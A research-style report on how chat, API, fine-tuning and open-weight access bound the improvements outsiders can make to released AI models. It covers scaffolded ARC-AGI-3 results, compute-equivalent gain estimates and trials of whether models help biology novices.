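# How Model Access Level Bounds the Post-Release Enhancement of AI Capabilities

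## Access levels and the gap between launch scores and later capability

An AI model can become more capable after release without being retrained from scratch. People outside the company write better prompts for it, run it many times on one problem and keep the best answer, build software around it, or train it further. Researchers call these techniques post-training enhancements. Which techniques a person can use depends on the access the developer grants, which ranges from a chat window to a downloadable copy of the whole model.

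A recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). That month ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score rewards finishing levels in few moves compared with first-time human players. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 85.1% on the same games when run inside the team's own software, for less than $20 a game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that it completed every public level at about 99% of the human standard of efficiency. Neither project changed the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI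 Community Leaderboard* lists the NVIDIA result under 9 July, the day of the general release, and a 99.0% result of Rodionov's under 15 July, six days later.

Furgale and colleagues call their comparison with ARC Prize's run only indicative because the budgets differed. The public games are an easier demonstration set, and GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the games, so Rodionov claims only that his agent has exhausted the public set. He did not test the agent on ARC Prize's private games.

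The first score was low partly because of how ARC Prize ran the model. The foundation deliberately uses plain software to keep comparisons between models fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings in its own service, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it. The public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but any paying customer can switch on the same settings, and the company already used them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created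 the benchmark, distinguishes general settings like these from software written for one benchmark, and accepts them if the tester clearly reports settings and cost. The later increases, to 85.1% and then 99%, came with outsiders' software, though differences in budget may account for some of the gain.

### Weights, APIs, fine-tuning and scaffolds

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

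Most people never hold a model's weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The customer's program sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and send text back. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which adjusts the weights to suit a particular task. A developer can also offer this as a hosted service, training a copy of the model on a customer's data and keeping the copy on its own machines.

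A scaffold, or harness, is software that calls the model repeatedly and manages what happens between calls, without changing the model's weights. In the NVIDIA system, the software starts each turn by giving the model its instructions, a record of earlier steps, and the current state of the task. The model answers with Python code. The software runs the code, records the output and any errors, and calls the model again, until the model submits a result that passes a check. For ARC-AGI-3, the researchers added about 50 lines of instructions for the model to write a small simulation of each game, predict what its next move would do, and revise the simulation whenever the prediction failed. Notes that persist from one level to the next also mattered. With GPT-5.5, an older model, the system scored 50.2% using a purpose-built memory and 38.4% using plain text files instead.

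### The four access levels

The table sets out what an outsider can do at each level, and what control the developer keeps.

| Access level | What the user sends | What comes back | What the user can alter | What the developer can see and withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Prompts and files, by hand, through the developer's application | Answers, and whatever the built-in tools produce | The wording and order of requests, and any settings the application offers | Can see every conversation; can change or withdraw the model for everyone |
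| API | Requests from a program, in any number the user will pay for and the limits allow | Outputs, sometimes with the probabilities behind them | Everything around the model: prompts, number of attempts, tools, scaffold | Can see every request but not the software that sends it; can limit or withdraw the service |
| Fine-tuning API | As for an API, plus training examples or a reward signal | Outputs from a hosted copy trained on them | Also the copy's weights, indirectly, by the training methods on offer | Can see training data and requests; can refuse a job or withdraw the copy |
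| Open weights | Nothing; the user runs the model on owned or rented hardware | Outputs and all internal values | Any parameter, and the code that runs the model | Cannot see local use; cannot recall copies |

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the same range of access into seven options. The first is a fully closed model, which outsiders cannot use, such as Google's Flamingo. The next four are hosted access through one application (Midjourney v7), an API (Claude 4), an API with fine-tuning (GPT-5), and downloadable weights (Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1). The last two add the training data and code, one with licence restrictions (BLOOM) and one without. Outsiders cannot enhance a fully closed model. The three options with downloadable weights can share one level here because all of them let anyone run the model and change its parameters, though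 published data and code make some of that work easier.

The last column of the table matters after release because a company that hosts its model can roll out a correction to all users at once. With open weights, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update, and removing a model from a download site does not delete existing copies.

Real products blur these levels. Chat applications now search the web, execute code and run agents that carry out multi-step tasks, all of which once required a programmer with an API. Rodionov's agent is a borderline case because he wrote a small controlling program that sends prompts to Codex, which is itself a finished OpenAI product with access to files, a command line and Python. The line between chat and API access therefore depends on whether a person must type each request or a program can send thousands,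 not on who has tools. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws the line in the same place.

Bucknall and Trager's paper is one of the main sources for the idea that access comes in grades. It builds on Toby Shevlane's notion of structured access, a controlled interaction that lets people use a system but prevents them from misusing, modifying or copying it. Bucknall and Trager asked how much access outside researchers need and sorted it into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as the training data. Irene Solaiman's earlier work had placed releases on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) then separated release from access. A developer may release a model that few people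 can use, because users also need hardware, money and workable software, and the model has to suit their language and purpose.

Ranking access in four levels is a simplification. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, regard the existing taxonomies as provisional and warn that describing access as a spectrum can suggest that usefulness grows in proportion to access, or grows equally in every field. Developers can also give different groups different access to the same model, as when outside evaluators get more than the public does. The four levels are ranked by what they permit, so how useful each step up is has to be measured for each task.

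### Launch score, realized capability and the enhancement gap

Three quantities describe what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch score, *L*, is the result that a model obtains in the evaluations run for its release. Realized capability, *R*, is the best performance that anyone outside the developer actually obtains afterwards, and it can rise as time passes. The enhancement gap is the difference on the same task:

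*G*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) − *L*

The gap on the public games is about 86 percentage points if ARC Prize's 13.3% is the launch score and Rodionov's 99% is the realized capability. It would have been about 61 points if the launch test had used OpenAI's two settings. The model and the outsiders' work are the same in both cases, so the gap reflects the effort put into the launch test as well as later invention. The gap can be negative if the developer tests with software or computing power that nobody outside can match. Percentage points are also an awkward unit because a score cannot pass 100%. Some researchers prefer compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

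ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series, provides a cleaner but smaller example. ARC Prize (2025) verified a method by the company Poetiq that has a model propose a solution, checks it and feeds the result back for another try. The method raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

### The enhancement ceiling

Realized capability depends on who happened to try what. To compare access levels one needs the best result that was possible, whether or not anyone achieved it. Write *S*(*e*) for the score a given model reaches with enhancement *e*, where *e* may combine several techniques. The enhancement ceiling is then

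*U*(*a*, *b*, *t*) is the maximum of *S*(*e*) over all enhancements *e* that access level *a* permits, that cost at most *b*, and that someone knows by date *t*.

Nobody can compute this maximum, because nobody can list every enhancement. Each result sets a lower bound on it for a given access level, budget and date, and better results raise that bound. Poetiq's 54% is a lower bound on what API access allowed at about $31 a task in late 2025, but it doesn't measure what was possible at $300 a task.

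Suppose a developer offered one and the same model at all four levels. An API customer can send by program any prompt that a chat user could type. A fine-tuning customer can do that and leave the training service unused. Someone with the weights can set up a private chat window, a private API or a private training run, and can also make changes that no hosted service offers. Each level's set of possible enhancements then contains the one before, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be lower:

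*U*(chat) ≤ *U*(API) ≤ *U*(fine-tuning API) ≤ *U*(open weights), for the same *b* and *t*.

The signs allow equality because the last two steps may add nothing on a task where retraining doesn't help. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reached a similar ordering based on working groups, a survey and interviews. Its *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that "capability overhang", meaning abilities that developers did not foresee, grows as access increases. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues were still asking evaluators to measure how access affects post-training enhancement.

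The same enhancement can cost more at one access level than at another, and comparisons at equal budgets hide this difference. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end NVIDIA processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more before servers. Retraining all its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 such processors, which would cost roughly $1 million at the price they give. Renting hardware or retraining only a small part of the model lowers the cost. For someone with a few hundred dollars, though, the right to alter every parameter of a model that size may add little to what an API already provides.

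The order depends on API customers being able to rebuild whatever the chat application contains. It can fail if the application has a search system or a way of managing long tasks that the developer does not sell separately, because chat users then have an enhancement that nobody else does, including holders of the weights. How much this matters varies a good deal. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, Furgale and colleagues got 82.2% from GPT-5.5 in their own scaffold, against 88.7% for OpenAI's Codex. On CyberGym, a security benchmark, they got 86.8%, against 64.9% for Codex. ARC Prize expects general methods like Poetiq's to move "behind the API" in time, which would give ordinary users for free what outsiders now build by hand.

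It can also fail because the models differ. Developers rarely offer their strongest model at all four levels, so the practical choice is often between a closed model and a weaker open one. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. Imbue (2026) tested several models on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a method that repeatedly mutates candidate programs and keeps the better ones. The method multiplied the score of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, by 2.8. The 95% result came with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose weights Google does not release. The open model gained proportionally more, but someone who only wanted to solve the tasks would have chosen the closed one.

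## Which improvements each access level permits

The ordering of the four access levels leaves open how much each step adds. Scores alone cannot settle this, because ten points on a mathematics test may be much harder to gain than ten points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first broad attempt to put post-training enhancements on one scale. They reviewed 16 techniques from published papers and grouped them into five types:

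- tools: teaching a model to use, for example, a web browser or a calculator
- prompting: changing the text that goes into the model
- scaffolding: building software around the model
- solution choice: generating several answers and choosing among them
- data: producing more or better material for fine-tuning

The types overlap, since an agent's scaffold often generates several candidate answers too.

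### Compute-equivalent gain

The common scale is compute-equivalent gain. It relies on the fact that models generally score higher with more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training them. Davidson and colleagues work the gain out in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
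3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% on a test, and 55% with a new technique. If models of the same family need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to reach 55% without the technique, its gain is 5.

Estimating *C′* is the difficult step, because nobody trains a series of large models just to find it. Davidson and colleagues relied on published scores rather than running experiments. They mostly looked for a small model that, with an enhancement, outscored a larger model without it. For instance, on a set of school mathematics problems, a 6-billion-parameter model outscored a 175-billion-parameter one when a verifier picked the best of its 100 answers to each problem. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so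 the verifier's gain was at least 26.

In a few cases, Davidson and colleagues fitted a line instead. If a score rises by *b* points each time training compute grows tenfold, an enhancement that adds *d* points has a gain of 10^(*d*/*b*). Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold that explores several courses of action and pursues the most promising, scored 39 points more than a simpler scaffold on a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4, trained with roughly ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. The gain from LATS is therefore 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this figure very uncertain because they fitted the line to only two data points.

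### The techniques sorted by least access

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the one-time training they required usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The figures come from Davidson and colleagues, who did not sort the techniques by access, so the table's first column is inferred from how each technique works.

| Least access needed | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, as a multiple of the original |
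|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chat only | Chain of thought: step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| API | LATS agent | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| API | Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
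| Fine-tuning API | Toolformer: training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning API | Training on the model's own checked solutions | Above 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | 1 |
| Open weights | Memory retrieval: an added component that looks up similar text | Above 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
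| Open weights | Large-scale data cleaning | About 5 on science benchmarks, above 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

Chat access is enough for the prompting techniques because a person can ask for step-by-step reasoning or paste in a few solved examples. LATS needs an API in practice because it calls the model so many times. On the coding benchmark, it tried five options at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice for each option, which explains the 80-fold cost. Someone could type those prompts by hand for one problem, but doing so for a whole benchmark would be impractical.

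The verifier requires training, but only API access to the model whose answers it scores. It takes in a question and a candidate answer and returns a score, so its training data consists of questions, sampled answers and labels marking which answers were right. An outsider can collect all of this through an API and train a separate model on it, without seeing or changing the weights of the model that wrote the answers. In the original experiment the verifier started as a copy of that model, so an API customer who has to start from a weaker open model may get less than the 26-fold gain.

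A more refined verifier judges each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, which brought a further gain of about 8. Training one requires seeing the steps, so an outsider cannot do it on a hosted model that keeps its reasoning private. People also have to label the steps. The training set had 800,000 step labels, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took thousands of hours, although the compute was only about 0.001% of that used in the original training.

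Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so it requires training access to the student but only outputs from the teacher. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from detailed answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a gain of about 10. Distillation cannot improve the strongest model available, because that model has no better teacher.

A fine-tuning API is enough when the customer can prepare examples and leave the training to the developer. In the coding example, a model wrote puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter threw out the wrong solutions, and the model trained on the rest. Memory retrieval adds new parameters to the network, so it requires control over the model's structure. Data cleaning needs access to the weights because the training run is so large. Google's researchers trained PaLM, an earlier language model, on 118 gigabytes of carefully prepared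 scientific text, using 1,024 chips for 29 days. A developer could run such a job for a customer, but it would be closer to a joint research project than to an ordinary fine-tuning order.

Some published results combine techniques that require different levels of access. The basic one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved 6.7% of its test problems. Changes to the training procedure, most of which an outsider would need the weights to make, raised this to 12.4%. Grouping candidate programs by behavior, which needs only sampled outputs, added nothing further when the system had 1,000 candidates to choose from.

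Budgets also limit outsiders. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Of that, 0.1% is $50,000 and 10% is $5 million. Many companies could pay for the Toolformer kind of training if a developer offered it, but few holders of open weights could afford the data-cleaning kind on a model that large.

### How far the figures hold

The gains in the table come from different models and different tests, so readers cannot use them to rank the access levels. Few-shot prompting has a higher figure than data cleaning on science questions, but nobody measured the two on the same model. Readers also cannot multiply the gains from several techniques to get a total. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when techniques are used for the same task, but they had too little data to check.

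The figures are less conservative than the term "lower bounds" suggests. Each bound applies to one benchmark, and a technique's inventors usually choose benchmarks on which it does well. When a paper allowed several comparisons on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain. The gains are also narrow. For example, Toolformer did not improve noticeably at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

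The estimate for chain of thought is fragile. It is based on PaLM, whose largest version had too little training for its size and so scored lower than its compute would suggest. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate for that dataset was meaningless. Most of the new datasets involved less mathematics, which explains part of the drop.

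A high gain can also mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on a particular test. If tenfold compute adds 20 points, a ten-point enhancement has a gain of about 3, but if tenfold compute adds only 5 points, the same enhancement has a gain of 100. A line fitted to the data-cleaning results gives a gain of 5 on one mathematics benchmark and 1,700 on another, from the same training run. Davidson and colleagues find some of these numbers implausibly high. The measure doesn't apply to many agents, because no amount of extra training lets a bare language model run code or browse the web.

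The gain also depends on how much compute was used to train the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute, so a single multiplier holds only at one reference level. A gain measured on GPT-3 therefore may not apply to a model trained with far more compute. Short summaries can easily omit these limits. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarizes the 2023 survey's result as an improvement equal to about five times the training compute, for generally less than 1% of the cost. That summary is fair, but it is not an estimate of how much an outsider can improve a model released in 2026.

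### What developers now build in before release

Davidson and colleagues drew on experiments with models from roughly 2020 to 2023, many of which had been trained only to continue text. Someone who added instructions, reasoning or tools to such a model was often the first to do so. Developers now do much of this work themselves.

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case. OpenAI gave o1, released in 2024, extra training on worked reasoning and then reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of advanced science questions. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic models it compared, the central estimate was around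 10 times. For Anthropic's models, the training and the longer thinking when answering contributed about equally. Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base, and it calls the estimates highly uncertain.

That leaves less for the user's prompt to add. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on GSM8K, one of the benchmarks on which the gain of 9 for chain of thought is based. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. It raised Mathstral-7B, which specialises in mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Adding solved examples from the GSM8K training set lowered Mathstral's score to 74.2% or less. The two stronger models also had fewer errors left to correct. All three models are well behind current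 systems.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared OpenAI's improvements to GPT-4 with its own. On 195 tasks for agents, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%. METR then raised it to 38% by improving the prompts and tools and training a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step, but this further rise was not statistically significant. The comparison may overstate OpenAI's share of the improvement, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It may also understate what outsiders can do, because METR had no access to the weights and could fine-tune only on examples, through OpenAI's service.

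OpenAI has since used more compute for this stage. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times the reasoning compute of o1. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller total partly to OpenAI's decision to prioritize post-training because it brought better returns.

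Building a technique into the product changes the enhancement gap and the differences between access levels, but not necessarily the ceiling. Suppose a technique requires API access and raises a model's score from 50% to 60%. If the developer leaves it out, the model launches at 50%, chat users stay there, and API customers can reach 60%. If the developer builds it in, everyone starts at 60%, which closes the gap and removes API customers' advantage without raising the best available score. The minimum access a technique requires can therefore fall over time. Toolformer had to retrain a model to let it use a search engine, whereas chat users today get one as part of the application.

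### What is left to gain

The best recent measurements concern API access. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, let each model process 5 to 30 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A simple scaffold summarised earlier material when the record grew too long and let the model submit again after a first answer.

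The larger budgets added an average of about 12 points over the usual ones on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They added about one point or less on two software benchmarks and a medical one. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. In the same runs, scores rose by 6 to 17 points between the first submission and the best level reached. A task counted as solved if any submission was right, so a user who could not recognise the right answer would usually gain less.

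McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so their results are lower bounds on what an API permits. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving with larger budgets. Developers may therefore have already made the easy gains on ordinary tasks, while the room for improvement on very hard tasks has grown.

Evidence on further training suggests that developers' own work is hard to match. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents received raw models and tried to turn them into useful assistants. Working alone, the agents closed 48.6% of the gap to the developer's own finished version, averaged over three benchmarks. With a journal of past experiments, a library of training recipes and a separate evaluator, they closed 75.1%. Someone relying on these agents would still have ended up with a worse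 model than the one the developer had already released. Skilled people might do better, and the experiment did not test how much further training would improve the finished version.

Estimates of the overall trend are much weaker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency about threefold each year. That rate includes improvements developers make before release, so it is not a forecast of what outsiders will add. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a trend estimate for the risk-assessment group SaferAI. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed, especially on how well different techniques combine.

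Without such experiments, the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret past progress. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the abilities that were easy to reach. The commenter guessed that spending very heavily on computation at the time of use might provide the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at a much higher cost. The original poster replied that people know far more about using models than they did three years earlier, and should expect similar progress in the next three years, even if nobody can name the techniques yet.

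The commenter's case is strongest for tasks that developers can check automatically and that resemble their training tasks. The commenter allowed that messier work might still have room for improvement. The ARC-AGI-3 games are easy to check but unfamiliar, and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its built-in reasoning, scored far higher on them once outsiders wrote software for it.

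## What chat users can add

Someone who has only a chat window can change what goes into the model and decide what to do with the answers. They can reword a request, add solved examples, upload documents, split a task into parts, ask again and check answers by hand. The developer controls everything else, including the model, the tools and any instructions the application adds.

### Wording and worked examples

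Chain-of-thought prompting is one of the most studied changes a user can make to a prompt's wording. At first, users had to write worked examples for each new kind of task, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A later version needed only a short instruction, such as "Let's think step by step". That instruction adds less now that developers train models to reason unprompted, a change that *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes.

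Pushkin and colleagues saw this on school mathematics with small models. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tried three prompts on successive OpenAI models, using the same GSM8K problems. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with the bare question, 93% with the step-by-step instruction, and 97% with a longer prompt that told it to use only the numbers given and no outside knowledge. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 did worse with the longer prompt (94.00%) than with the step-by-step instruction (96.36%). Khan argues that the longer prompt's rules kept GPT-4o from making plausible but wrong assumptions, while GPT-5 followed them too literally.

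Khan's evidence is limited. He ran each problem once, so the longer prompt's lead on GPT-4o amounts to four problems. He also lists GPT-5 under an identifier dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model, which leaves some doubt about which model he tested. GSM8K also leaves little room for improvement, because a model that already scores 96% can gain only about four points from any prompt.

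Results are more mixed on harder tasks. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions at six levels. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the top level, most of the open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because the added reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer and left it in a broken format. This failure matters much less in a chat window, where a person can ask for the answer again, than when a program has to read the output.

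Some wording still helps by making the model think longer. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling recent models to "think hard" because this gave more consistent results than letting the model decide. The guide also cites an accuracy drop of up to 36.3% for o1-preview on psychological tasks, but that figure compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it does not isolate the effect of a prompt. Chat applications increasingly offer the same control as a menu of effort levels. Most careful tests cover small or older models, so the effect of wording on the strongest models of late 2026 remains uncertain.

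Worked examples also require the user to have correct solutions to similar problems. Pushkin and colleagues found that such examples can also lower a score.

### Documents, subtasks and repeated questions

Uploading a document can give the model facts it lacks, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. The prompt, the reasoning and the answer share that space, so a long upload can leave less room for reasoning. In mid-2026, ChatGPT's Plus plan allowed about 32,000 tokens in its fast mode and 256,000 when the user selected the reasoning mode. A user with a larger archive has to choose what to include, which requires some idea of where the answer is.

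Splitting a task works much like a scaffold, except that the user does the software's job. The user asks for the first part, checks it, and pastes the result into the next request. This is practical for ten steps but not for a thousand. The user also has to know how to divide the task, and any early error they miss will affect everything after it.

Asking the same question again raises the chance that at least one answer is right, and the size of the increase depends on how often the model succeeds. Message caps limit the number of attempts, and they vary widely. In mid-2026 OpenAI let Plus and Go subscribers send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before switching them to a smaller model. For GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber gets 5 to 45 messages every five hours in Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models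 and limits* lists a limit of 15 messages a month for the Pro models on a Standard seat.

In the previous section's experiment, a verifier chose among 100 answers to each problem. A GPT-5.5 user could collect 100 answers in an afternoon, though reading them would take longer. Someone with 15 Pro messages a month would need nearly seven months for a single problem. OpenAI prohibits customers from extracting data from ChatGPT automatically, so they can't legitimately use a script to speed this up.

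Chat users also cannot see or control everything the application does with their prompts. Applications usually put the developer's instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and the user often cannot read or replace them. ChatGPT can also add reasoning automatically when the user has chosen the fast mode, unless the user changes a setting. Someone comparing two prompts therefore cannot be sure that the application treated both the same way.

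### Recognising a right answer

More attempts and more careful prompts help only if the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 57 people who had little experience of biological experiments. Ten, from non-science backgrounds, answered written questions both with and without AI models. The other 47 could program, and each typically completed one coding task, either with or without the models. Participants with AI access could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

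Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, novices with models averaged 0.253, while a model alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, novices with models scored 0.422 and a model alone scored 0.605.

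Realized capability is based on the best user's performance, so these averages do not make the enhancement gap negative, but they do show how far a typical chat user can fall short of a benchmark score. Most participants (83.1%) tried to check the models' claims, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even so, when participants with AI access said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was only about 45%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some participants overruled correct answers.

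Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 0.278 on it, above the best model's 0.211. This could mean that going back and forth with a model helps on more open questions. But a few participants found questions from the test posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

### The laboratory trial

Answering questions on a computer is very different from doing physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no technical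 guidance. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

Participants used an interface close to ordinary chat. They worked in a browser on laptops that the study provided, starting from a custom homepage. They could upload images and switch freely between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but had no specialised scaffolds. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Hong and colleagues do not state whether participants used the companies' standard applications. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants had fewer restrictions than normal subscribers.

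The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's own summary, gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
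|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences on the four tasks after the warm-up was statistically significant across all participants, though cell culture came close. People with AI models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than people without them. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit, with a modest benefit most likely.

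Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI models made no difference, though it does count against the very large effect the team had assumed.

Participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with AI models first requested materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. About 40% of them never uploaded an image, which might have helped with troubleshooting. Heavier users did not do measurably better at cell culture,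 and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial shows that a model's high score on biology questions does not guarantee that a beginner with chat access can do the work. Zhang and colleagues found that models of the same generation gave a large benefit on computer-based tasks, so much of the difficulty in the trial probably lay in the physical work. The trial does not measure the enhancement gap, because it compares people with and without AI models.

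The trial also provides little evidence of how much 2026 models would help. Participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They received GPT-5 six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Newer models may make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them, but neither change would give a beginner manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with added scaffolds and tools. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors adds that outsiders may need months to build useful tools on a new model. Active Site calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 and plans to repeat it.

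### What the developer changes

When OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, participants gained a newer model without learning anything new. Chat users get much of their improvement this way. In September, OpenAI (2026) let ChatGPT's voice mode use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or reason through harder questions. Later in the year, OpenAI replaced the "Latest" option in ChatGPT's menu with GPT-6 and moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model, while people who had specifically chosen GPT-5.6 Sol kept that model.

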